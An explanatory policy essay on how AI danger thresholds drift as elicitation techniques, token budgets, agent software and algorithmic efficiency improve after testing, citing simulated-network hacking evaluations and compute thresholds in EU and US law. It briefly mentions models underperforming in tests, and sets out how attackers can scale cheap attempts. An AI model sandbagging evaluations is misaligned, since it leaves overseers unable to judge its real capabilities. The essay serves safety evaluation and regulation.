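AI developers also cause part of the drift, whereas astronomers have no effect on the stars they study. Developers write software that lets models work for longer and use more tools, and they lower the price of tokens. The same companies set their own thresholds, under pressure from competitors. Anterola and colleagues argue that when one company adopts a weaker or less verifiable trigger, the others come under pressure to match it. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that society has never agreed on how much risk from AI is acceptable, and that AI's promoters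 have relied instead on arms-race reasoning, which speeds up adoption and compromises safety. Both arguments are about incentives, and neither measures how far a threshold has moved. Still, people who benefit from a laxer threshold can help to move it, which is a kind of error that astronomers don't have to worry about.

A model may also perform worse in testing than in use, and the European Commission's code requires testers to guard against this. But developers know some things about the future that astronomers would have to calculate. Signatories of the code must describe how they intend to develop a model further over the next six months. Unlike astronomers, who cannot change a star's brightness, developers can also delay a new tool until its safeguards are ready.

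Unlike a habitable zone, which has two edges, a danger threshold has only one, because no model is too weak to be safe. Astronomers must check the outer edge at the start of a period and the inner edge at the end. If the elicitation gap only grows, a developer just has to check the end of the period. No AI model corresponds to a planet that starts out too cold and enters the zone later.

Unfortunately, the remaining edge, the inner one, is harder for astronomers to place. The optimistic flux limit is 76% higher than the conservative one at the inner edge, but only 9% lower at the outer edge. Kasting and colleagues called the location of the inner edge the most important theoretical question about habitable zones.

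Flux is also a single number, while capability for harm has several parts that grow at different rates. Anterola and colleagues cite an analysis in which Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting security flaws but had a less clear advantage at finding them. They therefore propose separate thresholds for different kinds of attack skill. A model could have an ordinary overall score for "cyber capability" and still be dangerously strong in one skill.

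### No catastrophe to serve as an anchor

The optimistic habitable-zone limits rest on two observed planets, but no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe that could show what level of capability is dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum contrasts AI with aviation, where regulators can use data on past failures to set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too limited to support any numerical threshold.

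One catastrophe would not settle the matter either. According to *Are We There Yet?* (2025), astronomers typically assume that Venus once had liquid water and lost it when they calculate the optimistic inner edge. In simulations by Leconte and colleagues, a Venus that rotated as fast as Earth would have been in a runaway greenhouse since it formed, but they note that its slow rotation could completely change this result. Venus may therefore be a poor guide to planets that rotate faster. An AI disaster would likewise reflect particular attackers, defences and luck. A developer that based its late trigger on such a disaster would also have to wait for the harm that the threshold is meant to prevent.

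Models that have been widely available without causing a catastrophe provide some evidence that their level of capability is safe, much as the apparent rivers on early Mars suggest that the habitable zone reaches at least that far. But this evidence is weak when the harm is rare. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe were constant, five years without one would rule out, at 95% confidence, only a chance above about 45% a year. The chance is probably not constant, because attackers are still learning to use the models.

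Demonstrated capability is a better substitute. Before 2026, no model had completed the 32-step attack. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did so in two of ten attempts. Anterola and colleagues base their lowest cyber threshold on this change from zero to more than zero, and they point out that it would stand even if their estimates of harm changed. The limits based on Venus and Mars have a similar advantage, since they barely moved while scientists repeatedly revised their climate models. Still, the attack was on a simulated network without defenders, so completing it is evidence of ability but not of harm.

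Their rule also fails to prevent a single lucky run from deciding the result. They tried to prevent this by requiring the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, but with the type of interval they chose, one success is enough to meet that requirement.

### Working with a gap that nobody can predict

For stars of uncertain age, Ware and Young counted how often an orbit qualifies across many plausible cases. This method still works when the drift has no known law, and a developer can apply it to the elicitation gap. Suppose D is 30 and forecasters consider five values equally likely for the gap a year from now: 12, 15, 20, 25 and 30 points. The edge would be at 18%, 15%, 10%, 5% or 0%. A model that scores 9% today stays below the edge in three of the five cases, and one that scores 4% stays below it in four.

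These probabilities are only as reliable as the forecasts. A star's possible ages come from measurements and well-tested physics, while the five gaps in the example are judgements. An unexpected technique could produce a gap larger than any on the list. The calculation at least makes the judgements visible, so others can dispute them and compare them with what happens.

The developer also has to choose how long a model must stay below the edge. Ware and Young distinguish orbits that have been in the zone since the star's early life from orbits that stay in it for a fixed time. For a model on the developer's own servers, the fixed time is the interval until the next test plus the time needed to add safeguards. Once others have downloaded the weights, the developer can't add safeguards to their copies, so the model has to stay below the edge for as long as attackers might find it useful.

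## How much more capable does a model become after it has been tested?

Better elicitation has raised the scores of unchanged models by between almost nothing and about 30 percentage points. The gains are largest on tasks where a model can check its own work, such as hacking and programming. Most of these gains came from larger token budgets or better software that testers could have used on the day of release. Researchers know much less about how the elicitation gap grows in the months after release.

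These gains are separate from the progress between one model and the next. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). A developer can test each new model before releasing it, so the safety margin on GPT-5.6 Sol has to cover only what people later get out of GPT-5.6 Sol itself, including versions someone has trained a little further.

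### Gains in equivalent training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques that improve a model after its main training run, such as better prompts or access to a web browser. The techniques helped on different tests, so the researchers needed a common unit. They chose the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute a developer would have needed to get the same improvement without the technique. Suppose a developer trains a model with C operations, and a technique then raises its score. If a model without the technique needs C′ operations to reach the higher score, then

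compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Toolformer, for example, is a small language model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, although GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute. The gain on those tests was therefore equivalent to using more than 20 times as much training compute.

Most of the techniques in the review were worth a factor of more than 5, and some more than 20. Training a model to use them typically cost less than 1% of the original training run, though some made the model much more expensive to run. Asking a model to reason step by step was worth a factor of more than 9 on many tests and raised the running cost about tenfold. Generating 100 answers and using a trained checker to pick the best was worth a factor of more than 26 on a maths test and raised the running cost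 about 200-fold.

If a technique improves a model as much as five times the training compute would, the moving compute threshold falls to a fifth of its former value, but only for the kind of task the technique helps with. Training a model to follow instructions was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 3,900 times on a test of that skill, but gave no gain on many other language tests.

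Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other papers instead of running experiments, and most of the figures are minimum values. They could not say how much the techniques would improve a model when combined, though some combinations had large effects. Training on carefully cleaned data gave a figure above 67 on maths tests, and adding a majority vote among the model's answers raised it above 2,000 on two of them. Because so many people could afford such techniques, the researchers suggested a safety buffer.

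Many of these techniques are now routine. Developers train models to reason step by step and use tools before testing them, so current scores already include much of the gain the review measured. More recent measurements start from that higher baseline.

### Larger token budgets

AISI's *More compute, more capability* tested the same models on the same hacking tasks with different token budgets. It reports the results as a time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. One recent model's time horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task to about four hours with 50 million. For the most capable models, the same increase in tokens raised the estimate from about two hours to 14.

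AISI had estimated in February 2026 that the time horizons of successive models were doubling every 4.7 months. Going from 40 minutes to four hours takes about 2.6 doublings, so the larger token budget raised the time horizon as much as roughly a year of new models would at that pace. This gain was available from the day of release, since anyone could have allowed the model 50 million tokens then. A developer who discovers such a gain later is therefore usually correcting an old estimate rather than observing a rise in capability since the test. The exception is when attackers could not afford the tokens until later.

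Budgets matter this much because long tasks need more tokens. For each of 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens any model had needed with the time a person would take, and found that the two rose roughly in proportion. A task that would take a person an hour takes an AI agent millions of tokens, and a week-long task takes billions. A fixed budget therefore cuts off long tasks, such as a serious attack on a company, before short ones.

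Newer models also gain more from additional tokens than older ones. For models released over the past year, the upward trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A developer who applies the elicitation gap measured on last year's model to this year's will probably leave too small a margin.

Some testers now allow far more than 50 million tokens. In *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research organisation Epoch AI developed with METR, a model must rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. The current leaderboard allows ten billion tokens per attempt, and one run on a large task lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit almost perfectly in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI thinks the same job would take an engineer between two and 17 weeks. The model may have seen the original code during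 training, which would make the task easier. Still, at these prices an individual could afford token budgets hundreds of times larger than those in many safety tests.

### A simulated attack with up to 100 million tokens

Whether a model passes a test can depend on its token budget, as in The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step attack on a company network. The model starts with access to the network and has to explore it, break into one machine after another and take over the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

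AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports on runs of up to 100 million tokens in April 2026. Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access.

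No model finished with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped every run at 10 million tokens would have recorded no completions for Mythos Preview, the same result as for much weaker models. With a tenth of the budget that Anterola and colleagues specify, Mythos Preview would not have triggered their cyber threshold.

The evidence on whether these gains level off is mixed. In April, Mythos Preview was still completing more steps as its budget approached 100 million tokens, and AISI expected further gains beyond that. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a later paper by AISI's researchers, compared five models, including a newer version of Mythos Preview. Three were still improving at 100 million tokens, but the new Mythos Preview and the oldest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had stopped. The researchers suggest that Sonnet 4.5 had reached a step it could not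 get past, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the attack. Runs that have finished all 32 steps cannot improve further, so the test's length may account for part of the levelling off.

Those verdicts also depend on very small differences. The researchers call a curve flat if, over the last doubling of the budget, it grows by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase. With five runs of 32 steps each, one more step in one run adds 0.6 points. That is about two points per tenfold increase, enough to turn a flat curve into a rising one.

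### Tools and agent software

Agent software, also called a scaffold, runs a model's commands, returns the results and decides when to continue or stop. Better agent software can nearly double a model's score. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software bugs to fix, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with a simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one, according to *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025).

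Part of that 29-point gain came from knowledge of the test. The best agents used separate prompts for finding the bug, writing test cases and trying again, and they often used more computation. An attacker could prepare the same way for one type of target, so the gain matters for safety. But the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the software alone.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tried to isolate the effect of the agent software by running five models on 139 questions that require web browsing and reading files, with three attempts per question. One agent alternated between thinking and acting, one wrote a complete plan before starting, and one divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's scores with its best and worst agents differed by 28 points if attempts that crashed because of a software defect are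 excluded, and by 14 points if they count as failures. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the choice of agent changed the score by only 4 to 6 points.

Among the Anthropic models, the most capable one gained the most from structured agents on the harder questions, contrary to Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on their software. Some of this gain may come from the web-browsing tool, because the simplest agent used a different one from the other two. The models also ran with their reasoning mode off, so a separate planning stage may have helped them more than it would have with reasoning on.

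Other comparisons have found little or no gain. METR (2026) measured the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 on software tasks, first with its own general-purpose agents and then with the developers' commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. When METR resampled its results, Claude Code beat METR's simple agent in 50.7% of the samples, about what chance would produce, and Codex beat METR's agent in 14.5%. METR had seen no major improvement in earlier tests with other models either. One likely reason is that people usually supervise Claude Code and Codex, while METR's tasks allow no human help.

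*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, by Vats and Golev, found that the agents it compared differed in success rate by at most eight points when they used the same model. But some used up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as others. A test that recorded only success rates would miss this difference, even though people with much less money could afford an attack that used far fewer tokens.

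The large gains appeared in comparisons between a simple agent and one designed for the test, or between agents with different tools. Competent general-purpose agents usually scored about the same. A developer who tests with good software has probably captured most of what other general-purpose software available at the time could add. A specialised attack tool, or a type of tool that nobody has built yet, could still add much more.

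### Repeated attempts

An attacker may need to succeed only once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

If Mythos Preview's true success rate on the 32-step attack is 30%, five independent attempts give it an 83% chance of finishing at least once. Attempts on a single real target are not independent, because a failed attack may alert the defenders, but an attacker can move on to another company. Repeated attempts don't help on tasks where the success rate is zero.

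Models can also retry within a run. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, researchers let models keep submitting new answers until they succeeded, ran out of tokens or began to repeat themselves. This raised scores above those for the first answer alone by 6 points on FrontierMath, a set of advanced maths problems, and by 17 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions. 90% of the improvement came within three submissions on FrontierMath and within about a dozen on Humanity's Last Exam.

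On the academic questions, the gain was 25 points when the software told the model whether each answer was right, and 9 points when it did not. Hackers often get this kind of feedback from the target, because an exploit either works or fails. Someone following a model's advice in a biology laboratory would get slower and less certain feedback, so repeated attempts would probably help less. The study counts a task as solved if any submission is correct, which overstates the benefit to a user who cannot recognise the correct answer.

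Abandoning a long run and starting again sometimes helps. When the researchers divided the same number of tokens among ten shorter runs, the success rate on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath it rose by only three points, and three of the newer models did worse. Newer models usually gained less from restarting because they made better use of a single long run.

For hard hacking tasks, AISI and Irregular found that as the token budget per attempt grows, the average cost of a success first falls and then rises, because the extra tokens prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. An attacker who knows which budget gives the lowest cost can stop each attempt there and start over. A tester who gives each model one long run may therefore miss some of what the model could do if the same money were spent on several shorter runs.

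### Further training

Further training can raise a model's score as much as a new generation of models does. METR (2024) tested several versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, including setting up web servers, repairing computer systems and answering questions using a web browser. With the same simple agent, the version that had gone through only the main training run solved 5% of the tasks. The June 2023 release, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions and hold conversations, solved 30%. This gain of 25 percentage points is about as much as METR's best agent gained when METR replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4.

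METR then put considerable effort into building better agents for the June 2023 version. It added tools for browsing and editing files, and it trained a second model on almost 9,000 human ratings to choose the best of eight possible actions at each step. With these changes, the score rose from 30% to 38%, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. METR took this as tentative evidence that it is hard to improve a model dramatically once a developer has trained it competently to act as an agent.

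Both figures could be misleading. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the least-trained version, so someone could probably have got it to score above 5%. But METR could retrain GPT-4 only through OpenAI's limited public service, and it suspected full access to the weights might produce much larger gains. The tasks were also mostly harmless, and OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 less on the skills needed for dangerous tasks, which would leave more room for improvement on those.

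If a developer tests the finished version, the results already include the 25-point gain. The risk is greater when the test covers an early version, or when outsiders get the weights and can continue the training themselves. Davidson and colleagues estimated that in some cases the computing for this additional training would cost less than 0.01% as much as the original run. Many more groups could afford that than could afford to train a leading model.

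Developers also keep improving models that others have already tested. Within about a month of its first report on Mythos Preview, AISI tested a newer version. The newer version did better on The Last Ones, though that could have been chance. It also completed a second simulated attack, on a network with industrial control systems, in three of ten attempts. The earlier version had never completed that attack. AISI noted that capability can jump even when no new model is released. A test result therefore applies to one version of a model, and the developer should repeat the test after any substantial further training.

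### Do the gains level off?

A fixed safety margin is enough only if the model's gains after testing level off before they exceed it. If a model's score levels off as the token budget grows, the developer can measure where that happens and set the trigger level accordingly. If the score keeps rising, the right margin depends on how much attackers can spend.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* compares scores at commonly used token budgets with scores at much larger ones. The budget increase varies greatly between tests, so the fourth column below gives each gain in points per tenfold increase in tokens.

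| Test | Increase in token budget | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase (points) | Models still improving at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 | Most of the newer ones |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9 | 6 of 6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6 | 1 of 6 without feedback, 2 of 6 with it |
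| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1 | Mixed |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 of 6 |

Gains have nearly stopped on HealthBench and are small on SWE-Bench Pro. The average gain on TerminalBench was also small, at 1.3 points, but the budget there increased by only just over a third. On AISI's own hacking tasks, success rises by about five points each time the budget doubles in AISI's illustration, which would mean about 17 points per tenfold increase. All ten models AISI tested on those tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. So the evidence for levelling off is weakest in cybersecurity, where developers already worry about dangerous capabilities.

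On METR's software tasks, by contrast, quadrupling Claude Opus 4.5's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed the preliminary estimate of its time horizon. AISI suspects that additional tokens help most where a model can run code or test an exploit and then correct its mistakes. That would explain the flat results on medical advice, but METR's tasks also involve running code, so something else must explain why the larger budget made so little difference there.

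*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that studies AI risk, finds diminishing returns when it averages the ten best models at each level of token use. This is limited evidence that performance levels off. The averages combine different models, so they cannot show how far any one of them would improve. Returns can also diminish without the score levelling off. If a score rises by the same amount each time token use doubles, each gain takes more tokens than the last, but the score keeps rising steadily with each doubling until it approaches 100%.

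In that case, the margin needed to cover larger budgets is

margin = s × log<sub>2</sub>(B<sub>attacker</sub> / B<sub>test</sub>)

where s is the gain per doubling and the two Bs are the token budgets of the attacker and the tester. If s is five points, the developer tests with 50 million tokens and attackers use 400 million, the budgets are three doublings apart and the margin has to be 15 points. If attackers use ten billion, as Epoch AI's leaderboard allows, it has to be 38 points. A finite margin can therefore be enough even when the score does not level off, as long as someone can put a limit on attackers' budgets.

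Falling prices raise that limit. If the price of tokens halves, attackers can buy twice as many for the same money, and the margin has to grow by another five points. Testers could keep up by spending as much as attackers do, but to get reliable results they would have to spend it on several attempts at each of many tasks. AISI is therefore trying to predict performance at large budgets from cheaper runs.

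A plateau in performance may also apply to only one set-up. METR's GPT-4 agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens, but later models with methods for summarising their earlier work could make use of 100 million. Most of that change probably came from better models, though AISI could not determine exactly how much the software contributed. A developer should therefore treat a plateau as evidence about the model combined with the software it was using, and test again when better software appears.

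### Few tests follow the same model for months

To measure how fast the elicitation gap grows, researchers would have to test a model at release and again months later with the best tools available by then. Few have done so. The studies of token budgets and agent software mostly compare different set-ups at about the same time, which shows how large the gap can be but not how fast it grows.

METR's work on GPT-4 comes closest to measuring growth, because METR's successive agents roughly reflect a year of progress in its own software. The gain over that year was eight points, but the uncertainty range includes zero. Using eight points a year as a general rate would be risky, because METR was one team trying a limited set of techniques, and the models of 2026 make much better use of long runs than GPT-4 did.

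Laboratory tests can also miss what a large number of users would find. AISI's researchers deliberately used simple, general methods, while users will try many others. Suppose an approach works once in 1,000 attempts. A tester who makes ten attempts has about a 1% chance of seeing it succeed, while users who make 10,000 attempts between them will almost certainly see it succeed. Once a user publishes a reliable method, everyone else can use it.

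If a model also underperforms in tests, the true gap is larger than any of these measurements suggest.

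## How quickly does the computing power needed for a given capability fall?

The training compute needed for a given capability probably falls about tenfold each year. That is Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. At tenfold a year, a capability that took 10<sup>25</sup> operations three years ago would take 10<sup>22</sup> today. It would take about 10<sup>24</sup> at twofold a year and less than 10<sup>20</sup> at fiftyfold.

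### How researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency

Researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency from past models. For each model, they need the training compute, a measure of capability and the release date. Developers often keep the compute secret, and most tests become too easy within a few years, so the data are limited.

The simpler method is to choose a level of capability and find each model that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. A line through those models shows how fast the requirement falls. Aaron Scher did this at several levels for models from 2023 to 2025 in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The requirement fell 16-fold per year on the median line, and about 60-fold on an average weighted by Scher's judgement. Taking earlier studies into account, Scher expected it to fall about 20-fold over the next year, with an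 80% interval from 2 to 200.

Each line passes through only a handful of models, so one odd model can badly distort it. Ho gives the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI released about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and which performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two models alone would imply that the requirement falls about fivefold every month, or an implausible 244-million-fold in a year.

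The other method fits a single equation for compute, capability and time to all the models at once. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) first places models that took different tests on a common scale of capability. Its main equation gives a sixfold fall in compute per year, and a different way of fitting the data gives a 20-fold fall. A direct comparison of models that matched earlier ones with less compute gives about a tenfold fall, with individual cases ranging from twofold to 400-fold.

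In one paper, Ho estimated the growth rate with an equation, assuming that all developers have equally good methods and data at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill objected that they don't, and said the true rate might be as low as one-ninth of the paper's estimate.

For years the standard figure was threefold a year, from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues on models released between 2012 and 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites two similar figures: a guess of fourfold by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and an estimate of threefold based on the falling price of using open models. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because a training requirement and a price are different quantities. The 2024 paper also covered only pre-training, the main training run in which a model learns from a large body of text, while Scher looked at later models and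 included some of the training that follows. The gap between threefold and 60-fold therefore arises partly because the two studies measured different things.

That later training is one reason to think threefold is now too low. Early reasoning models, which developers trained to work through a problem before answering, did as well on some science and maths tests as older methods would have done with about ten times the training compute. But developers also tune models to well-known tests, which makes progress look faster than it is. One of Ho's checks gives a slower rate of two- to fivefold a year. It compares OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, which used about as much training compute five years earlier and did much worse on a broad test of knowledge. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and would trust no single number, but all these results would be hard to explain if the requirement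 were barely falling.

### Larger models may gain more from the same invention

Part of the measured progress may come from larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. A modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM when trained with 10<sup>15</sup> operations, and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. The paper extended the trend to 10<sup>23</sup> operations and estimated a total efficiency gain of more than 20,000 times from all the improvements it studied. Most of that gain came from the transformer and from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

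The training budgets of notable models have grown about fourfold a year. If an invention helps large models more than small ones, each year's larger models benefit more from it, so the data show steady progress even when nobody has invented anything new.

If new algorithms improve efficiency less at small scales, the compute needed for a given capability would fall more slowly as it got smaller. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates that for models trained with 10<sup>18</sup> operations, efficiency has doubled about every 13 months, compared with every eight months in Ho's 2024 paper. Even that gain came almost entirely from the switch to transformers. A regulator who assumed a constant rate would therefore expect dangerous models to fit on small computers sooner than they actually would.

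The evidence for this is limited, however. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments above 10<sup>18</sup> operations, so they extrapolated by a factor of 100,000 to get their result at 10<sup>23</sup>. Scale also cannot easily explain why models improved in the year before Ho wrote, when training compute grew little.

Better data may be the larger cause. Developers now filter their training text heavily and add text written by other models. In distillation, they train a small model to imitate a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of its training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model, so someone must train a large model before others can distill it into small ones. The compute needed for a new capability may therefore fall slowly until one developer achieves it, and quickly afterwards.

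### A 2023 threshold in today's terms

The moving edge for a compute threshold is C<sub>0</sub>/e(t), the original requirement divided by the gain in training efficiency since then. If efficiency doubles every h months, then e(t) = 2<sup>t/h</sup> after t months, and

C*(t) = C<sub>0</sub> × 2<sup>−t/h</sup>

Here h is the halving time, the number of months in which the required compute falls by half. If the requirement falls r-fold each year, then

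h = 12 / log<sub>2</sub>(r)

Suppose a regulator set a threshold at 10<sup>25</sup> operations three years ago, on the moving edge. If the halving time is eight months, there have been four and a half halvings, so the edge is now at about 4.4 × 10<sup>23</sup>. A halving time of 4.5 months gives 3.9 × 10<sup>22</sup>, and one of 14.3 months gives 1.7 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Ho's best guess, a tenfold fall each year, is faster still, with a halving time of 3.6 months.

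| Estimate | Fall per year | Halving time (months) | Where an edge of 10<sup>25</sup> is after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, at 10<sup>23</sup> operations | 2.2-fold | 10.4 | 9 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.8-fold | 8 | 4.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main estimate | 6-fold | 4.6 | 4.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| Ho's best guess, 2026 | 10-fold | 3.6 | 1 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
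| Scher's expectation | 20-fold | 2.8 | 1.3 × 10<sup>21</sup> |
| Upper end of Ho's interval | 50-fold | 2.1 | 8 × 10<sup>19</sup> |

The slowest and fastest rows differ by a factor of about 22 after one year and about 11,000 after three. A regulator that revises its threshold every year therefore needs a much less accurate estimate than one that revises it every three years.

### How soon cheaper models catch up

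The 10<sup>25</sup> threshold would miss Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026. According to Epoch AI, Moonshot trained it with about 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> in 2023. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests into one score, Kimi K2.5 scores 148 and GPT-4 scores 126. The difference is almost three times the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

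Kimi K2.5 also scored slightly higher than Grok 4, which came out half a year earlier and used about 86 times as much compute, according to an estimate that Epoch AI labels speculative. It is more likely that xAI got unusually little for its compute than that the compute needed fell at the implied rate of about 3,000-fold a year. The comparison still shows that a model trained with fewer than 10<sup>25</sup> operations can match one trained with far more than 10<sup>26</sup>.

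Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights and run it without the developer's safeguards. Epoch AI found that in the first five months of 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service. Public tests, whose questions developers can see, may overstate open models' capabilities. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on tests with secret questions.

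Open-weight models lag by a similar amount in hacking skill. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026 by the Chinese company Z.ai, with earlier closed models. On short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months before it. On the 32-step simulated attack, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before it. For most of 2025, open models had been six to ten months behind. AISI did little to improve the open models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

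AISI cautions that open models may not repeat the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. GLM-5.3 could still do real damage. It turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each.

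Open models are also cheaper to run. A 100-million-token attempt at AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. An attacker could make about 70 DeepSeek attempts for the price of one Claude attempt, although DeepSeek V4-Pro completed fewer steps on average than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some capable models don't need a data centre. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the leading models within a year.

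These lags limit what a developer achieves by restricting a closed model. If an open model with the same hacking skill appears six months later, the restriction has given defenders about six months to prepare.

### Compute thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and the developer then has extra safety duties. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission must adjust the threshold when technological developments make it necessary. It can do this by delegated act, without new legislation.

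The threshold dates from 2023. In 2025 France and Germany pushed for a higher one to reduce the burden on their own companies (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported revising it and giving developers a way to rebut the presumption. The Commission tentatively scheduled a delegated act for 2026, according to press reports summarised in Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026). But as of April 2026 it had not committed to a change, although tens of models were about to pass the threshold (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

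California's law, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and places its heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to these definitions every year, but only the legislature can change them.

New York's RAISE Act originally covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and over $100 million of computing to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Amendments signed in March 2026 aligned its definition of a covered model with California's. They also replaced the compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. The amended act takes effect on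 1 January 2027. It gives the state's financial regulator broad power to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), though changing a number in a statute normally takes another statute.

A revenue test does not go out of date when training becomes more efficient. But it measures a company's size, and a small company can train a dangerous model. If efficiency keeps improving, more of the developers who can train one will be small.

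Compute thresholds also depend on developers reporting their compute honestly. In November 2026, three civil-society groups and several researchers published an open letter asking European leaders to build the capacity to check such figures (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

### Should the threshold fall or rise?

*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that a training threshold must fall if developers can train catastrophically dangerous models with less compute than the threshold allows. This follows from the formula, because the harm a model could do does not depend on what other models can do.

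A threshold that rises with the largest training runs would instead keep the rules focused on the leaders. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, call such a threshold frontier-connected. In one version it catches every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far:

T(t) = F(t) / 10

where F(t) is the compute of that run. They forecast that this version would catch 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. Under a fixed threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the total would reach between 103 and 306 models by the end of 2028, and under one of 10<sup>26</sup>, between 45 and 148.

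The two proposals diverge quickly. Suppose both thresholds start at 10<sup>25</sup>, the required compute falls tenfold a year, and the largest runs grow 4.1-fold a year, the rate that Gundlach and colleagues cite for notable models. After three years, the falling threshold is at 10<sup>22</sup> and the rising one is at about 7 × 10<sup>26</sup>. The falling threshold tracks the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability, while the rising one tracks the compute that leading developers use, which grows every year.

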